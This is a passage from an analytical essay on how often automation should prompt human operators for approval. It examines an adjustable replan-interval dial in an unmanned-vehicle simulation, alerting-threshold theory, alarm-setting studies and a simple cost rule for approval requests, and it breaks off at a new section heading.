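
Automation can interrupt people less often by making larger requests or by spacing its requests further apart. Clare and colleagues let operators of the vehicle simulation choose the spacing. Many participants in the earlier experiment had ignored the fixed intervals, so the researchers wanted to know what interval people would choose and whether the choice would affect the mission.

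### The dial and the sessions

The Replan Interval Dial ran from 1 to 360 seconds, with a "manual replan" option that switched the prompts off. The upper limit was three times the longest interval in the earlier experiment. The lowest settings probably made little practical difference, because the planner usually needs about ten seconds to find a better schedule. Cummings and colleagues also say the replan button lights up only when the planner predicts that a new schedule will perform 10% better than the current one.

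The dial changed only the timing of the light and sound prompts, so an operator could set it to 360 seconds and still replan every 30 seconds. The interval between prompts and the interval between replans are therefore separate measurements, and their results were quite different.

Each of the 29 operators completed three 15-minute sessions. The dial started at 30 seconds in one session, 45 in another and 120 in the third, and the order varied between operators. Every session included the dial, so the experiment tested the effect of the starting value and had no comparison without a dial.

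The operators were 20 men and 9 women aged 18 to 31, and about a third had military experience. All had already used the simulation without the dial. Sixteen had taken part in an earlier experiment at least a month before, and the other 13 practised for 30 minutes just beforehand. The researchers measured utilization and mission performance as before, including the share of time that vehicles tracked targets. After each session, operators rated their workload and confidence from 1 to 5.

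### Averaging a setting that changes

An operator might turn the dial several times in one session, so the researchers needed a single number to describe the settings. They used a time-weighted average, which multiplies each setting *p* by the time *t* that it was in force, adds up the results and divides by the length of the session, *T*:

average = (*p*₁*t*₁ + *p*₂*t*₂ + …) / *T*

An operator who sets the interval to 30 seconds for 5 minutes and to 90 seconds for 10 minutes has an average interval of (30 × 5 + 90 × 10) / 15 = 70 seconds.

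The time-weighted average is longer than the average gap between prompts. The operator in the example gets 10 prompts in the first 5 minutes and nearly 7 in the other 10, an average of one every 54 seconds over the whole session. With the dial at 70 seconds throughout, the operator would get only about 13. Two operators with the same time-weighted average can therefore get different numbers of prompts.

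The starting value also affects the average directly, because it counts until the operator changes it. Suppose someone always wants 90 seconds but doesn't turn the dial for the first 5 minutes. Their average is 70 seconds if the dial starts at 30, and 100 seconds if it starts at 120. Their preference is the same in both sessions, but the difference in averages makes it look as if the starting value changed it.

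Switching the prompts off can't be expressed as an interval in seconds, so the researchers excluded the 10 of 87 sessions in which an operator did so at any point. Because those operators wanted no prompts for at least part of the session, excluding them makes the group look keener on prompts than it was.

### Where operators set the dial

Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, or 62%. Two operators never used it. Nine used it in only one session, which for seven of them was the session that started at 120 seconds. From the totals, nine others must have used it in two sessions and nine in all three. Operators who turned the dial made an average of 2.4 changes per session.

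The last row of this table is a calculation from the published figures, and the rest comes from the paper:

| | Start at 30 seconds | Start at 45 seconds | Start at 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never moved the dial (of 29) | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Time-weighted average, median | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |
| Time-weighted average, mean | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Final setting, median | 30 s | 45 s | 69 s |
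| Final setting, mean | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |
| Operators who ended with prompts off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Final setting, mean among those who moved the dial** | **about 105 s** | **about 112 s** | **about 83 s** |

Clare and colleagues concluded that the starting value had a "framing" effect that led operators to choose intervals close to it. The time-weighted average intervals differed significantly between starting values (p < 0.001), and so did the final settings (p = 0.041). The final settings are the fairer test because they exclude the minutes before an operator first changed the interval, but they give much weaker evidence. The paper's summary lists 22 comparisons, and about one in 20 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if nothing had any effect.

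The medians of 30 and 45 seconds come largely from people who made no change, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the starting value shaped people's choices. With 12 or 13 of the 29 operators still at the starting value, only a few others had to finish at or below it to put the median there.

Among operators who changed the interval and ended with prompts on, those who started at 120 seconds finished with the shortest average interval. These averages are estimates worked out from the means. In the sessions that started at 30 seconds, 27 operators ended with prompts on, and their final settings averaged 71.48 seconds. Twelve of them had stayed at 30, so the other 15 must have averaged (27 × 71.48 − 12 × 30) / 15, or about 105 seconds. The same calculation gives about 112 seconds for a start at 45 and 83 for a start at 120.

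This calculation assumes that switching the prompts off counted as using the dial, though the order stays the same if it didn't. A few settings near 360 seconds could also raise a mean substantially, and the people who moved the dial from 30 seconds were not all the same people who moved it from 120. Still, the figures fit inertia, where many people leave the dial alone, better than framing, which would draw people's choices towards the starting value even when they adjusted it.

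### How often operators actually replanned

The starting value had no significant effect on the average time between actual replans (p = 0.466). Clare and colleagues take this to mean that operators had their own preferences for how often to look at new schedules, regardless of the prompts.

Operators differed more from one another when the dial started at a longer interval. The standard deviation of their average replanning intervals was 6.5 seconds when the dial started at 30, 9.5 seconds when it started at 45 and 13 seconds when it started at 120 (p < 0.001). According to the researchers, a short starting interval led nearly everyone to replan rapidly, while a long one allowed both rapid and infrequent replanning.

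These differences are far smaller than those in dial settings, whose time-weighted averages had standard deviations of 56 to 68 seconds. If operators had replanned only when prompted, the two spreads would have been similar. Operators who chose very different prompting intervals must therefore have opened the comparison screen at fairly similar rates.

The researchers nevertheless write that the interval operators set "aligned closely" with the interval at which they replanned. The rank correlation was 0.325, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both intervals put operators in exactly the same order. Squaring it gives about 0.11, so the dial settings account for only about a tenth of the variation in how operators ranked on replanning. The low p-value (0.004) makes it unlikely that the true correlation is zero, but doesn't show that it is strong. If we treat the figure as an ordinary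 correlation and use rough averages of the standard deviations, an extra minute on the dial went with only about three more seconds between replans.

The correlation also doesn't show that people were following the prompts. Someone who likes to check schedules often might set a short interval to match that habit, and would have replanned just as often without the dial. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators who could set their own interval were more likely to follow the prompts. Testing that would require counting how often operators responded to prompts with and without the dial.

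### Results by starting value

| Measure | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | No significant difference | 0.214 |
| Targets found | Fewest when starting at 30 seconds | < 0.001 |
| Time that vehicles tracked targets | Least when starting at 30 seconds | < 0.001 |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Most when starting at 45 seconds | < 0.001 |
| Utilization | No significant difference | 0.318 |
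| Operators' own workload ratings | No significant difference | 0.931 |
| Operators' own confidence ratings | No significant difference | 0.838 |

Workload ratings averaged 2.83, 2.69 and 2.76 out of 5 when the interval started at 30, 45 and 120 seconds, respectively. Confidence averaged almost exactly 3 in every case.

Clare and colleagues conclude that operators successfully moderated their own workload with the dial, because workload came out the same wherever the dial started. They also conclude that starting with prompts that are too frequent can lower the system's performance. Both conclusions are plausible, but the experiment supports them less firmly than their wording suggests.

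### Whether the dial kept workload level

The claim about workload depends on a comparison with the earlier experiment, in which shorter fixed intervals made operators busier. That difference disappeared when operators had a dial to set the interval, and the researchers attribute this to the dial.

But the two experiments differed in other ways. The sessions with the dial lasted 15 minutes rather than 10. The operators also had more experience, since over half had taken part in a previous experiment with the same simulation, whereas participants in the fixed-interval experiment trained for about half an hour. Experience may affect workload, because the returning operators in the dial experiment were somewhat busier than the others (p = 0.061) and searched somewhat more area (p = 0.052).

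A result can also be significant in one experiment and not in another even when the two results don't differ significantly from each other. Even in the fixed-interval experiment, where participants could not set the interval, utilization did not differ significantly between intervals among the nine who followed the prompts.

The test found no clear difference in workload (p = 0.318), but that doesn't show that workload was equal. If we assume that operators' utilization had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, comparing two sets of 29 sessions would miss a true difference of five points about half the time. Five points would be 45 seconds of extra work in a 15-minute session, which is small but not negligible. To show that the starting value made no important difference, the researchers would have needed to decide how large a difference would matter and then rule out one that large.

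The experiment used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treated the 87 sessions as if they came from 87 people, although 29 people contributed three sessions each. This made differences harder to detect. A test for repeated measurements would have compared each operator with themselves, so it wouldn't have been affected by some operators always being busier than others. The choice of test matters little for the results with p-values below 0.001, but it weakens the findings of no difference in workload and replanning. If the comparisons by experience also counted each operator three times, they have the opposite problem and exaggerate the evidence.

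Even if workload was level, the dial may not have been the cause. Utilization includes the time operators spend replanning but not the time they spend hearing and ignoring prompts. Operators replanned at about the same rate from every starting value, so one would expect similar utilization. They could also have regulated their workload without a dial by ignoring the button, as many did in the earlier experiment.

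The researchers' description of how operators moderated their workload has a similar weakness. They write that, on average, operators who started at 30 or 45 seconds chose to reduce their workload and those who started at 120 chose to increase it. The average interval did lengthen in the first case and shorten in the second. But the median operator who started at 30 or 45 seconds finished at the same setting, and a longer interval reduces the number of prompts without necessarily reducing the amount of replanning.

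The 33 sessions in which nobody touched the dial could provide a partial check. The interval stayed fixed in these sessions, at 30 seconds in 12 of them, 45 in 13 and 120 in 8. If utilization rose with shorter intervals in these sessions but not in the others, that would suggest that turning the dial had helped. Clare and colleagues do not report this comparison. Operators might have left the dial alone because they were coping well, so the comparison would still be weaker than a randomized one. A convincing experiment would assign some operators a working dial and others a fixed interval, with the same three starting values for both groups.

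### Why performance followed the starting value

The performance results are harder to explain than the workload results. Operators found fewer targets when the dial started at 30 seconds, even though they replanned about as often and were about as busy as in their other sessions.

The researchers found no significant correlation between the time-weighted average interval and any performance measure. Performance should have varied with the settings people chose if operators who started at 30 seconds did worse because they kept shorter intervals and got more prompts.

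The sizes of the effects also count against this explanation. Dividing a Kruskal–Wallis statistic by the number of sessions minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that the starting value accounts for. That share is 20% for the time-weighted average interval, 21% for targets found, 21% for tracking time and 31% for hostile targets destroyed. If the starting value had affected the mission only by changing the average interval, its effect on mission results should have been weaker than its effect on the interval, but for hostile targets destroyed it was stronger.

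Prompts in the opening minutes might have caused operators to find fewer targets, before they adjusted the dial. All the targets are hidden at the start, and a dial set to 30 seconds would produce about four prompts in the first two minutes, compared with one at 120 seconds. The light and sound of each prompt could break an operator's concentration without adding to their utilization. Such a short disturbance would barely affect averages over the whole session. If so, the shortfall in targets found should appear early in the session, and the recorded discovery times would show it.

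The planner could also have contributed. In the earlier experiment, longer intervals increased the area searched even when the operator accepted every schedule. But this effect depends on how often the operator approves new schedules, which probably varied little with the starting value in the dial study. The area searched did not differ significantly either.

Differences between the missions could also explain the result. Each operator flew three different scenarios, which Clare and colleagues describe as similar in difficulty. They report varying the order of the starting values, but don't say how they matched those values to the scenarios. If the 45-second start always came with the same scenario, and its hostile targets happened to be easier to reach, starting at 45 seconds would appear to improve performance. This would explain why performance differed while replanning, utilization and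 the operators' own ratings did not, and why the number of hostile targets destroyed peaked at the middle value.

The tracking results give this possibility some support. In the earlier experiment, Cummings and colleagues detected no human input that improved tracking, which the planner managed 79% to 99% of the time. Tracking depends so heavily on the software and the targets' movements that it seems more likely to vary with the scenario than with the initial interval. This explanation is still a guess, but checking the original records would settle it quickly.

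Clare and colleagues present the performance results as confirming the earlier experiment. The results for targets found are consistent with it, with 30 seconds the worst of the three intervals. The results for hostile targets destroyed conflict with it, because the nine participants who followed the fixed prompts destroyed about the same number at every interval. The case against starting at 30 seconds is therefore reasonable, but the evidence that 45 seconds is the best starting value comes from only one measure in one experiment.

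### The 2010 abstract and its recommendation

An earlier conference abstract gave a different impression of how operators used the dial. The same three researchers, Maere, Clare and Cummings, presented *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* in Valenciennes, France, in August 2010, two years before the full paper. They reported that operators favoured particular replanning intervals wherever the dial started, and recommended that future systems let operators adjust how often the automation generates new plans for approval.

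The design in the abstract matches the 2012 experiment, so the abstract and the 2012 paper probably describe the same work. But the 2012 paper emphasises that operators stayed close to the starting value. Clare and colleagues don't cite the abstract or explain the change.

The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The abstract's "replan intervals" could mean how often operators actually opened the comparison screen, which did not depend significantly on the starting value in the 2012 results either. It could also mean the settings of operators who moved the dial, whose final intervals no longer followed the order of the starting values. On either reading, operators could have had stable preferences even though many never used the dial to express them.

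Maere and colleagues also reported a trade-off that is missing from the 2012 paper. When operators replanned more often, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. The increase in destroyed targets makes sense, since new attack tasks wait for the operator's approval. But the operators chose how often to replan, so the abstract's claim that replanning caused the difference is too strong. For instance, people who replan often may also be quicker at identifying hostile targets.

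If the trade-off is real, it is a better argument for letting operators set the interval than the workload results are. No single interval would suit both a mission that mainly needs tracking and one that mainly needs hostile targets destroyed, and the operator may be the only person who knows which matters more at the moment. A designer could offer a fixed interval for each type of mission, but that would not help when priorities changed partway through.

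The 2012 paper still recommends adjustable prompting, but more cautiously. It concedes that letting operators set the interval did not improve overall performance, but argues that it could help them avoid dangerous levels of workload. Neither claim rests on a comparison with a fixed-interval group, so the adjustable setting may have helped or hurt performance. The operators' ratings don't resolve this, because nobody asked whether they preferred having the setting to working without it.

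### Related and later experiments

There is no known published replication of the dial experiment. None of the group's other studies with the same simulation compared a dial with a fixed interval.

One experiment gave operators control over the planner's goals. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, traced the idea to complaints from participants in the fixed-interval experiment, one of whom wrote that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do". In the new experiment, 30 people flew missions with a planner that had fixed goals, one that let them choose a single goal, or one that let them combine several equally weighted goals.

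Neither performance nor workload differed significantly between the fixed and adjustable planners. Operators rated their performance and confidence highest when they could combine several goals. Limiting them to a single goal, such as finding new targets, improved results on that goal but also led to some violations of the rules of engagement, including destroying a target without permission. A setting that changes only the timing of prompts could not have resolved the complaints that led to this experiment.

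Other studies looked at the opposite problem, operators with too little to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues ran four-hour sessions that required input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues then tried to keep operators attentive over four hours with chimes that sounded more often at some times than others, in a pattern fixed in advance. Nine students each completed one session with the chimes and one without.

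The chimes did not significantly change performance, workload or attention, and the scores were, if anything, slightly worse with them. Some participants found the chimes confusing because they were already watching the screen when the chimes sounded. Participants were busy for 14.6% of the session, mostly with work they had created themselves, while the required tasks would have kept them busy for 2.1%. This resembles the dial experiment, where operators who started at 120 seconds were the most likely to turn the dial and on average shortened the interval.

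One participant in the study with chimes may have benefited from them. He was the most easily distracted of the nine, and his attention rose and fell with the frequency of the chimes. He scored above the group average with them and below it without them, although his own score was lower in the session with the chimes. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that such alerts could help people who are often distracted, but he was only one person, and they singled him out after seeing the results.

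Letting operators set the interval might have been more useful in the busier experiment that Clare ran for his 2013 doctoral thesis, where prompts at fixed 30-second intervals kept operators above 70% utilization almost the whole time.

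## Whether operators can find a good setting

The dial experiment recorded which interval each operator chose, but not whether the choice was good, because nobody knew the best interval for a given operator and mission. Researchers who study alarms avoid this problem by using tasks simple enough that they can calculate the best setting and compare it with the one people choose.

An automated planner could estimate how likely each of its plans is to be bad and ask the operator only about those above a set level of risk, just as a smoke alarm sounds only when the smoke is thick enough. That level is called the alerting threshold. Operators who control it also control how often the planner asks.

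### Hits, misses and the best threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of deciding between two possibilities on imperfect evidence. Applied to approval requests, it has four outcomes:

- **Hit:** the system asks about a bad plan.
- **Miss:** the system stays silent about a bad plan.
- **False alarm:** the system asks about a good plan.
- **Correct silence:** the system stays silent about a good plan.

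The theory treats the risk scores of good and bad plans as two overlapping bell curves. d′, the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, measures how well the system tells good plans from bad. Lowering the threshold catches more bad plans but also produces more false alarms. Only a larger d′ reduces both missed bad plans and false alarms at once, and operators can seldom increase d′.

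Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the standard formula for the threshold with the best expected result:

best ratio = ((1 − P) / P) × ((V correct silence − V false alarm) / (V hit − V miss))

Here P is the probability that a plan is bad, and each V is the value of an outcome, which is negative if the outcome is undesirable. The result is a threshold for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the plan were bad than if it were good. The system should ask about any plan whose ratio is above the threshold.

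Suppose that 2% of plans are bad, missing a bad plan is 50 times as harmful as a needless request, and the other two outcomes do no harm. The best ratio is then (0.98 / 0.02) × (1 / 50) = 0.98, so the system should ask unless the evidence makes a plan look safer than usual. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful, the best ratio is 4.9, and the system should ask only when the evidence is at least about five times as likely with a bad plan as with a good one. The system should therefore ask when the plan's chance of being bad is more than 1 in 51 in the first case and more than 1 in 11 in the second.

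How much this changes the number of requests depends on d′. The following figures assume a d′ of 2 and 1,000 plans, 20 of them bad:

| Cost of a miss | Best ratio | Requests | Bad plans caught | Requests that are justified | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 175 | 17 | 10% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 47 | 12 | 25% | 99.1% |

When missing a bad plan does less harm, the operator should want about a quarter as many requests and accept that eight bad plans get through instead of three. Most requests are needless in both cases, even though the threshold is right. An operator who sees nine false alarms in ten requests therefore can't conclude that the system asks too often.

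The last two columns show the system's predictive values. The positive predictive value is the probability that something is wrong given that the system asked, and the negative one is the probability that nothing is wrong given that it did not. The positive value follows from Bayes's theorem:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × P) / (hit rate × P + false-alarm rate × (1 − P))

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which Botzer and colleagues call diagnostic values, don't depend on how common bad plans are, but predictive values do. The system in the first row asks about 84% of bad plans and 16% of good ones. When 2% of plans are bad, 10% of its requests are about bad plans. If 20% of plans were bad, that share would rise to 57% at the same threshold.

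Low positive predictive values are normal in practice. *Attitude of resident doctors towards intensive care units’ alarm settings* cites a study of intensive-care alarms that found a positive predictive value of 27% and a negative predictive value of 99%.

### Settings that people chose in a factory simulation

Botzer and colleagues tested whether people can find the best threshold for a warning light when they know how common faults are and what each error costs. In their first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students decided whether to make or discard each product in a series. The light turned red if a product was probably faulty and green if it was probably intact, and the students had no other evidence. They set the threshold on a sliding scale and could change it after every ten products.

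Each batch of 40 products had a fault rate of either 15% or 85%. One type of error cost 120 points and the other cost 50. The screen always showed the fault rate and the costs, but the researchers randomly divided the students into three groups with different further information:

- One group saw nothing else.
- One group saw the diagnostic values of whatever threshold they were considering.
- One group saw its predictive values.

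The second experiment, with 57 students, used a baseline combination of fault rate and costs, plus two variations. One variation changed only the fault rate and the other only the costs, by amounts that moved the best threshold to the same place. Someone who weighed both factors correctly would have made the same adjustment each time. The researchers excluded three people from each experiment for leaving the threshold at an extreme value.

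No group set its thresholds correctly. People usually moved them in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern researchers call "sluggish beta". The group with predictive values lost the fewest points in both experiments, 8.67 per product in the first and 7.48 in the second. The group with no extra information lost 11.75 and 12.76, and the group with diagnostic values fell in between. All three groups spent about the same time choosing, so effort probably doesn't explain the difference in scores.

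The average settings show where predictive values helped. The scale is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so 0 is neutral and a higher number means fewer red lights:

| Experiment | Fault rate | Costlier error | Best setting | Group with predictive values | Group with diagnostic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.72 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.92 | 1.17 |
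| 1 | 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.88 | −0.77 |
| 1 | 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.73 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 30% | False alarm | 1.72 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 30% | Miss | −0.86 | 0.39 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 85% | False alarm | −0.86 | −1.61 | −0.34 |

Students who saw predictive values adjusted well to the fault rate but hardly at all to the costs. In the first experiment, their settings at a 15% fault rate differed by only 0.2 between the two sets of costs, but should have differed by 1.7. Their average setting was closer to the best one than the diagnostic group's in four of the seven situations, and farther from it in the other three. They did worst in the sixth row, where the costs alone called for a much lower threshold. Predictive values therefore have an advantage, but it depends on what has changed.

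The students' accounts help explain this. Many said they looked for a setting that made one of the displayed probabilities about 95% and the other about 85%. But the best setting can make one of these probabilities much lower. The published hit rates imply a d′ of 2.5, at which the best setting in the fourth row would have made the green light correct only 72% of the time. The group shown predictive values chose a setting that made it correct 82% of the time, which led to too many of the more serious errors.

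This rule of thumb would do much more damage if bad plans were rare. In the earlier example with 20 bad plans in 1,000, an operator who wanted four out of five requests to be justified would have to set the threshold so high that the system caught only two of the 20. Botzer and colleagues say their account predicts such extreme thresholds when faults are very rare, but they didn't test that prediction. They therefore support showing predictive values only where faults are not very rare, which excludes much of the work that approval requests are for.

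It's also unclear how much the students gained from having a control. With a d′ of 2.5, a student who left the threshold at 0 and always followed the light would have lost about 9 points per product in the first experiment and 6.4 in the second. With the best settings, the loss would have been about 5 and 4.7. So the best-informed group did slightly better than leaving the threshold at 0 in one experiment and slightly worse in the other. Bad thresholds were only part of the reason, since students in the first experiment also overruled the light 5% to 10% of the time. But the students had studied statistics and knew the exact fault rate and costs, which an operator in the field would not know. Botzer and colleagues recommend setting thresholds automatically from a model wherever possible.

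### Wrong adjustments and uninformed preferences

An earlier study suggests that manual adjustment is less harmful. *An Empirical Study of Adaptive Warnings* (Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, 1998) compared people who adjusted a warning threshold themselves with people whose system adjusted it optimally. According to Botzer and colleagues, the two groups performed almost equally well, even though about 30% of the manual adjustments went in the wrong direction.

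These results are compatible because setting the threshold slightly off its best value raises the total cost only a little. In the example where a miss costs 50, the best ratio, 0.98, gives a total cost of about 314 per 1,000 plans. Doubling or halving the ratio raises the cost by less than 10%, since the extra errors of one kind largely replace errors of the other. Setting it five times too high raises the cost by about 45%. An operator can therefore make many small adjustments in the wrong direction without much harm, but will find it hard to tell from the results which direction was right.

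Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, asked whether people prefer the threshold that helps them more. Their 47 participants corrected spelling in four passages using two simulated spell-checkers. One marked every misspelling, while the other missed some but wrongly marked fewer correct words. On passages of the same difficulty, the two tools made the same total number of errors.

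Which tool worked better depended on the person and the passage. On easy passages, stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the more sensitive tool, while weaker editors did better with the less sensitive one. On difficult passages, weaker editors did better with the more sensitive tool, and stronger editors did about equally well with both. This is some of the best evidence that a single threshold can't suit everyone, but the 30% figure should be treated with caution because the researchers identified the stronger editors by their errors in the same task. When they measured ability with a separate dictation test, the relationship between ability and threshold on easy passages was not significant (p = 0.098).

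Thirty-five participants said which tool they preferred, and they were not significantly more likely to choose the one that had helped them more (p = 0.23). Better spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people for whom the choice made a bigger difference. The sample is too small to show that people choose at random. If 65% of people could recognise the better tool, a test with 35 people would still fail to detect this more than half the time. Participants stated their preference only after finishing the work and never set a threshold, so the result is better evidence of how well people judge a tool from experience than of how they would use a control.

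### Why the right setting is hard to find

Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users often cannot set a threshold correctly, for two reasons. It is hard to work out the right setting, especially because people react strongly to false alarms, and to collect the information needed to calculate it. The paper analyzes when users could succeed, but doesn't measure how often they fail.

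A false alarm interrupts the operator immediately, but the operator may never discover a miss, or may discover it weeks later with no obvious link to the setting. In a small study of software that marks brief disturbances in sleep recordings, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), four of the eight participants wanted a higher threshold and only one wanted a lower one. One participant said they would rather add a few missed marks than delete many wrong ones. That preference is sensible for someone who goes through the whole recording anyway and will notice what the software missed, but an operator who relies on approval requests to find bad plans does not review the plans that the software lets through.

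Operators' confidence is a poor guide to what they have missed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied substantially.

Just estimating P would take a long time. A 15-minute mission with a prompt every 45 seconds presents 20 plans, and if 2% are bad, most missions contain none. Over 25 missions, or 500 plans, an operator would expect to see about ten bad ones, but the count could easily be anywhere from four to 17, so the estimate would still be rough. By then the planner or the missions might have changed. Without such figures, people have to rely on impressions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which is mainly about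 placing checkpoints in long tasks, notes that people's willingness to confirm an agent's work depends on both how reliable it is and how reliable they believe it to be.

The threshold also changes how the operator responds, which the formula leaves out. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) distinguishes compliance, acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, trusting its silence. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance. In the experiment, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching for other aircraft with the help of an imperfect alert. When a lower threshold made false alarms outnumber misses by four to one, pilots complied less, but both their accuracy and their tracking improved, because pilots who can trust the alert's silence have more attention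 left for flying.

This result is a reason not to assume that fewer false alarms are always better, but it may not apply to rare events, because about half the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course. *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) describes a more general model in which the person and the warning system each make a decision and work as a team. In that model, the best threshold usually differs from the one in the formula. An operator would therefore need to know P, the costs, the system's accuracy and how their own attention would change with the setting.

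### What operators know that designers do not

The designer doesn't have all this information either. A software company may know how often its agent makes mistakes on average, but not how much harm a mistake would do to a given user at a given moment. If a developer moves from a throwaway prototype to a live database, the harm from a miss may rise from 10 to 50 within a minute, which nearly quadruples the best number of requests in the earlier example.

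Hospitals give operators this kind of control because patients differ. Botzer and colleagues mention that small children normally have faster heart rates than older ones, so identical alarm limits would cause needless alarms for some. The nurses in *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* consulted physicians and adjusted thresholds to each patient's condition. In one study cited in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, adjusting heart and breathing rate limits by about 15% reduced the number of alarms that needed no action by up to 43%. The review urges caution about such findings, and a fall in needless alarms doesn't by itself show that staff missed nothing important.

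People with local knowledge don't always use it. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff had changed the heart-rate limits for only half the patients, and judged the changes to be typically "reactive, ineffective, and too late". Others may not want to adjust the setting themselves. In the study of sleep recordings, only three of the eight participants thought the threshold was right, yet six opposed having a slider to change it.

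*Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) provides the strongest experimental support for user control. In a simulated computer security task, it compared a warning system whose threshold people could choose with one that had a fixed low threshold. People who could choose trusted the system more, reported less workload, followed more of its alarms and performed better.

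However, most people who had the choice preferred high thresholds. They may have performed better because they got fewer false alarms, and a fixed high threshold might have worked just as well. To test whether choosing itself helped, a study would need to assign each person in the control group a threshold that someone in the other group had picked. A study of forecasting software came closer to doing this. As Botzer and colleagues describe it, Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002) found that people who chose an accurate forecasting model did significantly better than people who were assigned the same model. Other people chose inferior models, so letting users choose did not improve performance overall. Those who chose accurate models may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

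People also differ in how much risk they accept. Wiczorek and Zirk found that participants who took more financial risks chose higher thresholds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of approval requests from coding agents, treats whether an action is risky as a subjective judgement because people's risk tolerance differs. If the operator bears the loss, a higher threshold may be a legitimate preference. But if the loss falls on an employer or its customers, the operator saves time while someone else carries the risk. Even a perfectly informed operator may then choose a threshold that is too high when everyone's interests are counted.

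### What to show beside the control

Operators are best placed to judge the costs, while the software or its maker is usually better placed to estimate how common bad plans are and how many the system would catch. A useful control would combine the two. At a minimum, it would need to show the following for whatever setting the operator is considering:

- how many requests to expect, per hour or per 100 steps
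- how many of those requests would concern bad plans
- how many bad plans would go ahead without a request
- how many past cases these estimates come from

The third figure matters most because operators can't observe it. It should be a count, since the difference between settings looks small in percentages when bad plans are rare. In the earlier example, silence is correct 99.6% of the time at one setting and 99.1% at the other, but the number of bad plans that get through rises from three to eight. Botzer and colleagues also cite several studies in which people worked out predictive values more accurately from counts than from probabilities.

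The figures still don't include the cost of each error, and the students in the factory simulation gave costs too little weight even when the screen displayed them. An interface could ask operators how many needless requests they would accept to prevent one missed bad plan. An answer of 50 corresponds to the ratio of 0.98 in the example, and an answer of 10 to the ratio of 4.9. The software could then mark the matching position on the scale and let the operator choose another. This design follows from the experiments, but none of them tested it, and people may find answering the question as hard as choosing a threshold.

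Finding out how many bad plans get through also takes a lot of work. Someone has to review a random sample of the plans the system didn't ask about. At the lower threshold in the example, only about one in 264 of those plans is bad, so finding ten would take more than 2,600 reviews. A company could pool reviews from many users, but the pooled estimate might not fit an operator whose work is unusual. Planting known bad plans would be a much faster way to estimate the hit rate, but only for the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant.

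### Why a timer is different from a threshold

The comparison with alarms is limited because the dial on the vehicle console didn't sort schedules by risk. If prompts come at set intervals and bad plans turn up at random, a setting that shows the operator half of all plans will show half of the bad ones and half of the good ones. Asking more often then raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate equally. The positive predictive value stays at 2% at every setting, so displaying it beside the dial wouldn't help the operator choose one.

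A timer also has a different best setting. In the example where a miss costs 50, reviewing a randomly chosen plan saves 0.02 × 50 = 1 on average and costs 0.98, so every review is just worthwhile. If a miss costs 10, a review saves only 0.2, so none is worthwhile. On these assumptions, the operator should review either every plan or none. An intermediate interval makes sense only if something else changes with it, for instance if each additional request gets less attention or the current plan becomes outdated.

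In the vehicle simulation, the button lit up only for an improvement of at least 10%, and operators couldn't adjust this alerting threshold. Raising it to 20% would have removed the least valuable prompts first, whereas lengthening the interval delayed valuable and trivial prompts alike.

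## Calculating when to ask

An approval request is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of making it. Reviewing an action prevents a loss only when the action is wrong and the person notices, which gives a simple rule for a single request:

ask if error probability × loss × chance that the person catches the error > cost of asking

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong action takes 60 minutes to repair, and answering a request takes 15 seconds. Without a request, the average loss is 0.02 × 3,600 = 72 seconds per action. A reader who catches half the errors saves an average of 36 seconds of repair per request, which is more than the 15 seconds spent answering. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command, the saving is only about 10 seconds, so asking loses time overall. Asking saves time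 only if the reader catches more than 15/72, or about 21%, of errors.

More careful reading usually catches more errors but takes longer. If 45 seconds of reading caught 80% of errors, it would save about 58 seconds, for a net gain of 13 seconds. The reader who catches half the errors in 15 seconds gains 21. The most careful review is therefore not always the best, though it would be here if the loss were ten hours instead of one. The rule also leaves out any loss from a mistaken refusal.

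### Acting, asking or doing nothing

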